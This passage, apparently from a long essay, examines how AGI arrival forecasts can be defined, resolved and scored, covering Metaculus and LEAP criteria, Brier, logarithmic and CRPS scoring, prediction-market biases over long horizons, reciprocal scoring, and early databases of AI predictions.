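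### Exact tests that may miss the point

Metaculus has been trying to define AGI with exact tests for nearly seven years. The web address of its first question, opened in January 2020, still contains the words "artificial general intelligence," but the title now says only "weakly general": *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Matthew Barnett's question from later that year began as a "stronger operationalization," as its web address shows.

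The weaker question relies on four tests, and in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three as passed, leaving only a classic Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing a short Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, and GPT-4 with the SAT, a college entrance exam. But the question requires one unified system to pass all four tests, and Mollick combined results from three systems. A single newer model could probably pass the three tests he counted, though someone would still have to test it.

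Another problem with the conversation test is that it refers to the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), ended with the result "Ambiguous." Another, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters and then closed with its outcome still undecided.

Barnett's question requires a single system that can do all of the following:

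- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8-scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each

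Any of three things can settle the question: a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could do all this, or a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts of his choosing. The second is surprisingly lenient, because a company could settle the question without its system building the Ferrari, as long as people found the company's statement credible.

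The criteria have also changed. An older copy on Manifold requires both the 90% average and at least 75% on every subject in the exam set. The version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* saved in March 2026 requires only the average. An AI that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would meet only the newer requirement. Manifold's market is meant to follow Metaculus but displays the stricter condition, so traders there may be betting on a test that no longer applies.

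On October 26, 2026, both questions were still open on Metaculus. The weaker one had a median of September 3, 2027, and the middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029. Barnett's had a median of November 8, 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In March, the median for Barnett's question had been September 2032. The April 2030 figure people also quote comes from an older copy of the question.

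Precise criteria make disputes rarer, but an AI may meet them without being what people had in mind. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator won't consider the system that settles Barnett's question general enough to be AGI. The criteria could also be too strict. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would change the economy without settling the question.

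Loose criteria stay closer to what people mean, but people then argue about whether the event has happened. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to settle as "yes" if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had been achieved. One trader wanted to bet but rejected that condition because industry experts "are biased." The rule also left open which experts had to agree, and how many.

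### Letting a panel vote

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to combine a precise definition with human judgment. For LEAP, it defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists.

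A footnote to the institute's own summary instead requires AI to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In a profession with a million members, about 100,000 are above the 90th percentile, and only one is at the top. A panelist using the footnote might wait years longer to vote yes than one using the main definition.

The vote settles who decides, but panelists must then forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as AI. By 2050 many of the present members will have retired, and the result will depend on who replaces them. The present members already disagree about current AI. In LEAP's first survey, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Connacher Murphy, who worked on the survey, reported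 that some respondents thought AI had already reached this level in 2025, while one critic thought the description was close to AGI.

That critic, Yarrow Bouchard, also objected to how the institute reported the answers, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The institute had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description in 2030 as the best match. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute announced that they saw a 23% chance of it. But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

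Suppose two panelists both answer 30%. The first is certain that 30% of the panel will choose rapid progress and 70% will choose something else. The second thinks there is a 30% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone chooses it, and a 70% chance that nobody will. The answer is the probability of rapid progress only for the second panelist, because the first is sure that rapid progress will lose the vote. Since both gave the same number, nobody can recover the probabilities from the survey answers.

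Murphy defended the question on the grounds that, when there is no objective test, asking people to predict a later vote makes it possible to reward accurate answers. He thought the results could still count as probabilities that one description would fit best, but conceded that the institute should have included the words "best matching" when it presented them. By December 2, 2025, the institute had changed its report, which now states the result as the average expert expecting 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. Bouchard gave much of the credit to a blogger called titotal, who had persuaded the institute that its original presentation was an error.

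The 2026 question about AGI doesn't have this flaw, because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree, though that is still the probability of a vote's outcome.

### A bet and a contract

Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. They wrote unusually detailed rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one machine and three people, by text for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

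These rules leave little to argue about once the interviews are over. But nobody has to hold the interviews, and a machine that could do any job would still fail if it answered too quickly or knew too much. Someone would have to train it to imitate human limitations, which has little commercial use. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* (Long Bets hosts the wager) lists a related question on which traders, in November 2025, gave a 52% chance that AI would pass by the end of 2029. Manifold's *AGI When?* suggests the same rules as a way to date AGI, so someone who reads only the title will mistake a forecast about imitating humans for one about general ability.

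Microsoft and OpenAI had much more at stake. Under the agreement they announced in October 2025, Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. So they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, so those rights would expire even if the experts never agreed.

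The software developer Simon Willison has traced the clause's later history. In February 2026 the companies said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement. Since April 27, OpenAI has been free to offer all its services through any cloud provider, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). Microsoft therefore gave up its exclusivity without a ruling that OpenAI had achieved AGI, and that part of the deal no longer depends on one, whether or not the panel still exists.

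### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this effort is misdirected, because no level of capability will produce sudden effects when AI reaches it. Companies need years to reorganize around a new technology, however good it is, so a business or government couldn't learn what to do next from an announcement of AGI.

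Others doubt that "AGI" refers to any definite level, and the usual answer is that "every task" is definite enough. In the discussion of *AGI is Here*, one commenter points out that people coined the term as a contrast to narrow AI, which can do some things as well as a person but not others, so "AGI can't have exceptions." Someone in the same discussion suggests that treating something as a single point is useful only from far away. A person across the city can ask which way their house is, but the question makes less sense when they are standing in the hallway.

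HLMI's threshold of "every task" is coherent but hard to check. A single task that AI can't do shows that HLMI hasn't arrived, but no test can cover every task. If an AI succeeds at all of *n* randomly chosen tasks, a tester can be 95% confident only that it would fail at fewer than about 3/*n* of all tasks. After 300 successes, it could still fail at about 1% of tasks. Most checkable definitions therefore require only a certain share, such as LEAP's 90%.

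The threshold also addresses only the objection that AGI can't be defined. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and still maintain that nothing special will happen on the day AI crosses it. They are probably right about that day, since by the time AI can do the last task, it will have been doing most of the others for years. But a milestone can be worth forecasting even if nobody notices when it is reached. Nothing special happened on the day the world's urban population overtook its rural population, but knowing the approximate year in advance would still have helped a city planner.

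In September 2026 several people announced that AGI had already arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience to "the AGI era," and in an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who had made a similar claim in March, said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Forrester, a consultancy, did use a definition, which it had published 13 months earlier. By that definition Astra is "competent AGI," the first of four stages, though Forrester also calls it "barely competent." Publishing a definition early stops people from adjusting it to fit the result, but others may still reject it.

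Within days, Bauschard (2026) responded skeptically in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, noting that OpenAI hadn't officially declared AGI and that Brockman's claim was about how people would later see the period. Bauschard's verdict was "proto-AGI," because the evidence didn't show that Astra was better than people at most economically valuable work. A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores relied on heavily optimized prompts.

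A forecast has to specify the evidence that would settle it, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This test requires AI to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserved its reasoning between requests. A forecast that AI would reach 90% in 2026 would be right only if the adapter counted. ARC Prize also warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

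Which system produced the evidence also matters. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model produced the proof and that Astra then formalized and checked it. As AGI Society observes, this is evidence about what OpenAI can do, but not necessarily about what Astra can do.

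Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, replied to Huang with criteria that predated Astra. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten very different tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of an AI's generality. People can still dispute the choice of tasks, but they can do so before anyone knows which AI will pass.

### Forecasts that hold only under a condition

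The AI Futures Project now gives dates only for progress as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, those dates will be neither right nor wrong. This is a reasonable way to separate a question about technology from one about politics, but anyone who has to plan for what will actually happen needs both answers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of the milestone by a certain date if there is no slowdown, a 30% chance of a slowdown, and a 10% chance of the milestone if one happens. The overall probability is:

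(0.70 × 0.70) + (0.30 × 0.10) = 0.52

The condition needs resolution criteria as much as the event does. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, and that AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown in research. Canceling one release probably isn't a substantial slowdown, while a two-year international ban on training larger models certainly would be. Unless the forecast specifies which delays between these extremes count, a forecaster whose date has passed could blame almost any of them. The forecaster could instead state in advance that the forecast is void only if, for example, a law or a written agreement stops the three leading labs from training new models for at least six months in total.

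Even a well-defined condition can make a good forecaster look bad, because slowdowns are more likely when AI is advancing quickly. Imagine 100 possible futures, in 50 of which AI would reach the milestone by 2028 if nobody interfered. In 30 of those 50, alarmed governments stop AI from getting there. In the other 50 futures, progress is slower and governments do nothing. A forecaster who gives AI a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2028 without interference is right. But the forecast can be checked only in the 70 futures without a slowdown, and AI reaches the milestone by 2028 in 20 of those, or 29%. Over many forecasts of this kind, the forecaster would appear to have expected AI too soon.

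## Scoring a forecast before and after its date

Once people agree on what would settle a forecast, a scoring rule can turn the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The two best-known rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes":

- Brier score: (1 − *p*)² if the answer is yes, *p*² if it is no
- logarithmic score: −ln(*p*) if the answer is yes, −ln(1 − *p*) if it is no

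The Brier and logarithmic scores are both penalties here, so lower is better, although some websites reverse the sign. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a logarithmic score of 0.22. If the event didn't happen, the scores are 0.64 and 1.61. Someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25 and 0.69.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Giving forecasters points equal to the probability they put on whatever happened is a bad idea. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows why using a die, and the same problem arises with AI forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 30% chance of reaching some milestone this year. The table shows the average score for stating various probabilities, if that belief is right.

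| Stated probability | Simple points (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Infinite |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The forecaster does best under the simple rule by claiming that the milestone is impossible, but does best under the other two by giving an honest probability. For the Brier score, the average penalty for stating *q* when the true chance is *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster can change only the second term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

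Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if forecasters can get their best average score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with devising the first such rule in 1950 and John McCarthy, who also named artificial intelligence, with first clearly stating the general idea in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write that these rules also encourage care, since a forecaster who works out a better probability can expect a better score.

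Proper rules can still disagree about which forecaster is better. One forecaster might give 99% to three events and 1% to a fourth, while another gives 50% to all four. If all four events happen, the first forecaster has a very slightly better average Brier score (0.245 against 0.250) but a much worse average logarithmic score (1.16 against 0.69). This is because the Brier score never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic score grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for anyone who would be badly hurt by a confident mistake.

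### Scoring a whole distribution of dates

A single deadline can make a nearly correct forecast look bad. A footnote in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes an event that happens on July 14 when the question asked whether it would happen by July 7. A forecaster who gave the event a high probability a year earlier was only a week off, but gets the same score as if it had never happened.

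The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) solves this by using every possible deadline. In effect, it asks for each date whether the event has happened by then, scores each answer with the Brier rule, and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by date *x*, and *y* is the date it happens. The term **1**{*y* ≤ *x*} is 0 for dates before the event and 1 from then on. If *x* is in years, the score is in years too, and a forecaster who is certain of a single year gets a penalty equal to their error in years.

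The next table compares two forecasters, using only the end of each year as a deadline to keep the sums short.

| By the end of | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 10% |
| 2028 | 80% | 30% |
| 2029 | 100% | 50% |
| 2030 | 100% | 70% |
| 2031 | 100% | 85% |
| 2032 | 100% | 95% |
| 2033 | 100% | 100% |
| **Score if the event happens in 2028** | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| **Score if the event happens in 2030** | 1.68 | 0.47 |

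If the event happens in 2030, the narrow forecaster's penalty is 0.2² + 0.8² + 1², or 1.68, because the event still hasn't happened at the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual date, and the narrow forecaster gave 2030 none, so the penalty would be infinite. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score for dates and prevents this by adding a little probability to every date in the question's range. The CRPS seems the better choice for arrival dates, since a planner would much rather have a forecast that is one year off than thirty.

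Neither the formula nor the table allows for "never." LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that AGI would not be recognized this century. If a forecaster puts that 20% on "never" and AGI arrives in 2050, the rule adds 0.2², or 0.04, for every later year, and the total grows forever. The usual remedy is to stop counting at a fixed date, such as 2100. Curve-fitting can also hide the possibility of "never." When Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's answers, they chose a type of curve that assumes human-level AI will eventually arrive, and they warn that some researchers may not have believed this.

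### What one missed date proves

Forecaster A gives a 50% chance that human-level AI will arrive by the end of 2027, and forecaster B gives 10%. A reader thinks that one of them has the odds right, and that it is equally likely to be either.

| Outcome | Brier score, A | Brier score, B | Chance A gave it | Chance B gave it | Reader's new trust in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 ends without it | 0.25 | 0.01 | 50% | 90% | 36% |
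| It arrives in time | 0.25 | 0.81 | 50% | 10% | 83% |

If the year ends without human-level AI, the outcome is one to which A gave a 50% chance and B gave 90%, or 1.8 times as much. A reader who trusted the two equally should therefore lower their trust in A from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. A reader who started with 80% trust in A would still have 69%. A's Brier score is 25 times as bad as B's, which makes the evidence against A look stronger than it is.

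The difference between two logarithmic scores, unlike the ratio of two Brier scores, measures the strength of the evidence directly. A's penalty is 0.69 and B's is 0.11, and the difference, about 0.59, is the natural logarithm of 1.8.

An arrival in 2027 would be much stronger evidence, because A gave it five times the probability that B did. This is typical of early dates. Nearly everyone thought a year without human-level AI was fairly likely, so such a year does little to distinguish their forecasts, while the arrival of human-level AI would surprise some of them a great deal.

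A missed date reduces trust in a confident forecast much more than in a tentative one. If A had said 95%, the reader's trust would drop from 50% to 5%; if A had said 99%, it would drop to 1%, and if A had said 20%, only to 47%. Nathan Benaich's "AGI 2027" came without a probability, so when 2028 begins nobody will be able to say which of these drops applies.

### Scoring a forecast that is still running

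A forecast that extends over decades can start earning scores after a year. The method is to work out the hazard rate for each year and score it as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question. Someone who gives human-level AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 28% by the end of 2028 and 46% by the end of 2029 has made these three forecasts:

| Year | Hazard rate | Logarithmic score if the year passes without the event |
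|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.105 |
| 2028 | 18 ÷ 90 = 20% | 0.223 |
| 2029 | 18 ÷ 72 = 25% | 0.288 |

The three penalties add up to 0.616. This is the logarithmic score for the 54% chance that the original forecast gave to reaching 2030 without human-level AI, so scoring the forecast in pieces doesn't change the total. If AI arrives in 2029 instead, the last penalty becomes −ln(0.25), or 1.386, and the total equals the score for the 18% the forecaster originally gave to 2029. The Brier score doesn't add up like this.

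Until human-level AI arrives, running scores always favor people who expect it late. Someone who is certain that it won't arrive before 2100 gets a perfect score each year it doesn't arrive, and an infinite penalty if it arrives before then. A running score is most useful for comparing forecasters who both thought there was a substantial chance of arrival in the past few years.

The years also have to carry weights that nobody can change afterward. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, broke this rule by averaging a forecaster's scores over however long the question stayed open. They give the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a one-year question, and no chance after that. If it happens, the question closes and those two weeks make up the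 whole average. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who states *p* for the two weeks and 0% afterward can expect a penalty of:

0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

The honest answer, 10%, gives 0.081. The best answer is 74%, which gives 0.026. On a two-year question, someone who believes that an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day, and none later, should claim 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, but that comes from entering 1% in their own formula as 1.)

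This matters for human-level AI because a question about its arrival can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. The solution is to set the weights in advance. Metaculus treats each day of a question as a separate question, and if the event happens early, the remaining days stay in the average with a score of zero. Without this correction, people forecasting Metaculus's example, whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, could gain by predicting close to 100% at first and something lower later.

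A correct scoring formula doesn't help if forecasters ignore points they would receive years later. A forecaster in the top 1% on another platform, CSET-Foretell, wrote under a question about antitrust lawsuits that a "yes" would earn a lot of points, while a "no" would probably take five years to resolve, by which time they wouldn't care about the score. Anyone who predicts AGI for the 2030s has the same reason to disregard their score.

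### Forecasters who move the date

A forecaster who revises the date every year can never be wrong if people look only at the latest forecast. Suppose that in January of every year from 2027 to 2031, someone gives human-level AI a 70% chance of arriving within two years, and it hasn't arrived by the end of 2031. Four of the five forecasts have failed, with a Brier score of 0.49 each, and the fifth has a year left to run.

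The two-year periods overlap, so it would be unfair to count these as four separate failures. Scoring by year avoids counting anything twice. If the hazard rate is the same in both years, a 70% chance within two years means about 45% a year, and the chance of five years passing without the event is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. That is strong evidence against the forecaster, but much weaker than the 0.8% from multiplying four 30% chances together.

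Scoring every version of a forecast doesn't punish people for changing their minds. Metaculus weights each prediction by how long it stood, so forecasters get credit for a good revision from the day they make it. If an event happens at the end of a year, a forecaster who gave it 10% for nine months and 60% for the last three gets an average Brier score of 0.65. This is better than the 0.81 for staying at 10%, but much worse than the 0.16 for saying 60% all year.

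A revision can also make a forecast worse. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 49 AI researchers the same question they had answered in a 2016 survey. The researchers' combined median for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change could be due to chance. If high-level machine intelligence arrives in the 2030s, the 2016 forecast will have been closer, and a record that kept only the 2019 forecast would make these researchers look like worse forecasters than they were in 2016.

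### One event can't show who is calibrated

A weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" hundreds of times, and anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, so the same check is impossible. Its arrival in 2031 would be compatible with a true chance of either 5% or 50% for that year. Splitting the forecast into years gives more numbers to score, but they all describe the same process and end with the same event.

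Adding more forecasters doesn't help much either. If a thousand people predict the date, their forecasts are all scored against the same outcome. An early arrival would give everyone who predicted an early date a good score, whether they had studied the question for years or copied a friend, so a thousand good scores would be little better evidence about that group's judgment than one.

Luck therefore has a large influence on scores. If A's 50% for 2027 was exactly right, B would still get the better score half the time. Even several questions may be too few to reveal the better forecaster. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five questions in which one player knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others. That player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Deliberately misstating the forecast on two of the questions raised this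 to 17.3%, because extreme forecasts win more often when only the top few places count. If the public remembers only the person who came closest to the date of AGI, forecasters have the same reason to exaggerate.

With enough forecasters, somebody will have named almost any year. If twenty people each pick a different year from 2027 to 2046 and AI arrives within that period, one of them will be right. That person's success reveals very little about their judgment unless the reader had singled them out beforehand.

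If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, nobody would be left to score forecasts after it arrived. People would only ever see scores from years in which it hadn't happened, and those scores always favor forecasters who expected it later. A long series of poor scores for early dates would therefore be weaker evidence against their view than it seems, but this also makes the view very hard to test.

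In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), 15 experts proposed priorities for research on AI forecasting, and the study found that checking forecasts that have only partly come due was among the most important. One approach is to ask forecasters about nearer events, which give many outcomes to check instead of one. But *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive."

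### Why markets price distant events badly

People who distrust experts often prefer forecasts based on market prices, since traders lose money when they are wrong. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and a price of 30 cents supposedly means a 30% chance. This method works much better for events next month than for events in 2040.

For months in 2025, traders on the market Polymarket could buy a contract for about 96 cents that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that a buyer would earn about 4.2% and have to leave the money with Polymarket for most of the year. Other investments paid about as much, so even someone with no doubt had little reason to push the price higher.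 Gebele and Matthes therefore treat a price as a probability multiplied by a discount factor, which shrinks as the wait for payment grows.

The effect is large over the periods that matter for AGI. At 4% interest, a dollar guaranteed in 14 years is worth 58 cents today. If a market that pays no interest asks whether AGI will arrive by 2040, even a trader who is certain it won't should pay no more than 58 cents for "no." The price of "yes" could therefore be as high as 42 cents without giving that trader a reason to bet against it.

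Waiting also pushes prices toward 50 cents. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) attributes this to the different amounts of money that the two sides of a bet tie up. At a price of 20 cents, betting on an event costs 20 cents and betting against it costs 80. If the price is two cents too low, someone who bets on the event expects a return of about 10%. If it is two cents too high, someone who bets against the event expects only 2.5% and may well prefer a savings account, so prices that are too high last longer than prices that are too low. At 80 cents the reverse is true, and prices that are too low last longer.

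Page and Clemen studied 1,787 prediction markets in 2013 and found that prices were fairly accurate close to the deadline but biased toward 50% further from it. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds the same on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi. Big traders don't necessarily correct this bias. On Kalshi's political markets, it was stronger in trades of more than 100 contracts than in trades of one contract.

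Distant markets are also less accurate because the distant future is harder to predict. On Polymarket, Gebele and Matthes found an average Brier score of 0.032 for prices less than 30 days before settlement and 0.107 for prices more than 180 days before. Most of the difference comes from this difficulty, so removing their estimated discount improved the second score by less than 1%. The discount matters mainly for events that traders consider nearly certain, where it accounted for between 48% and 88% of the growth in error with time, depending on the estimation method.

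Kalshi began paying interest on open bets in 2024, and Polymarket did the same for selected long-term markets in 2025. It is too early to measure the effect on real long-term markets, so Maresca simulated it with language models as traders. Extending the deadline from four days to two years moved prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with roughly 6 in theory and 5 to 11 in Page and Clemen's data. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that traders would bet from 17% to 62%. These results are encouraging, but language models may trade more rationally than people, and two years is short for an AGI forecast.

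Interest doesn't solve another problem, which is that the winner's money may be worth less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expect to be dead next year have no reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be extremely rich. Someone who bets on AGI gets paid in one of those worlds if they win. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and thinks that a dollar will be worth half as much to them if it does. A fair price for "yes" would be 50 cents, but this trader should pay no more than 33:

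0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.5 × 0.33

People disagree about how far the value of money would fall. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a reply to Chow and colleagues, thinks new products would make extra money more useful than the simple argument implies, but not enough to overturn that argument.

Two people can partly avoid both problems by having the skeptic pay first. A skeptic might give a believer $100 today and receive $200 in 2030 if human-level AI hasn't arrived by then. The believer can spend the money while it is still useful, but the skeptic has to trust the believer to pay up after losing.

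Metaculus avoids these problems because its forecasters don't stake money, so its AGI dates may be easier to interpret than a market price. But its forecasters will have to wait just as long for any points they win.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring lets an organizer score forecasters before the outcome is known. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks everyone to predict the other group's median forecast. More accurate predictions earn larger prizes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reason in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that if a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

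The reasoning depends on that expectation. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Once they have all settled on one of these answers, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modeling, they have to do it too to match her answer.

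To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly divided them into three groups. The first could win a prize for accuracy, the second could win one for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. The median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, where lower is better, so the group predicting the superforecasters did as well as the accuracy group, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61).

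This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try. However, the questions resolved within four weeks and there was plenty of past data on them, so the participants could reasonably assume that experts would be close to the truth. That assumption is much harder to justify for the date of human-level AI.

In their second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records to predict each other's estimates of US COVID-19 deaths under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. In August 2020, their combined median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The teams would have scored well under reciprocal scoring because they agreed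 with each other, even though their forecasts were much too low.

The same could easily happen with AI, since superforecasters were the group that most underestimated progress in Todd's scoring. Someone who had foreseen that underestimate, and whose prize depended on matching a panel of superforecasters, would have done best to forecast less progress than they expected. Karger and colleagues recognize this danger and recommend panels with strong records, because nobody would then expect a bias, but those records come mostly from forecasting world affairs rather than AI.

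Forecasters with private information have a similar reason to leave it out of their forecasts. As a remedy, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This helps when the evidence is an obscure article, but not when it is an AI company's unreleased results, which outsiders can't find however many of them look.

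In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their forecasts differed from their beliefs by 15% on average, so deliberate distortion was probably a smaller problem than shared error.

In their 2022 report, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, for long-range questions that are hard to score in the ordinary way. For AGI dates, it could make forecasters work harder and explain their reasoning to people who disagree. But unlike a panel vote on whether AGI has arrived, reciprocal scoring can be done before AGI arrives. A high score is therefore evidence that a forecaster understands the other panel, and it is only as good a guide to the date as that panel is.

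## Reading the record of past predictions and expert surveys

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI for more than seventy years. Every predicted date that has passed was wrong, which was inevitable because human-level AI hasn't arrived. The record would look just as bad the day before it arrived, however good the forecasters were. In 1902, every past date predicted for powered flight had also been wrong, yet powered flight was achieved the next year. Forecasts that human-level AI would not arrive before a certain year, such as 2000, did come true, but hardly anyone collects them.

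The record is more informative about whether forecasters agree with each other, whether experts' dates differ from other people's, and whether the dates change in response to new evidence.

### Ninety-five dates in one database

The best-known attempt to check these things is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong (not the author of the seer-sucker theory) and Kaj Sotala. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had systematically searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, and 95 of them predicted when AI with roughly human abilities would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year, the "median AI" date.

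Some statements are easier to turn into dated forecasts than others. Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 can be recorded as written. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, but it takes a careful reading of the paper to work out what would count as one. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. The 30% is how often the computer would fool the questioner, not the probability of human-level AI by 2000, and the statement may not be a forecast of human-level AI at all. Recording a forecast as a single year also discards the forecaster's uncertainty.

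The 95 dates varied widely. The most common prediction, from experts and non-experts alike, was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala could not tell the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed, and concluded that nobody seems to have expertise in predicting AI timelines. They also found no evidence for the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

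### What survived the correction

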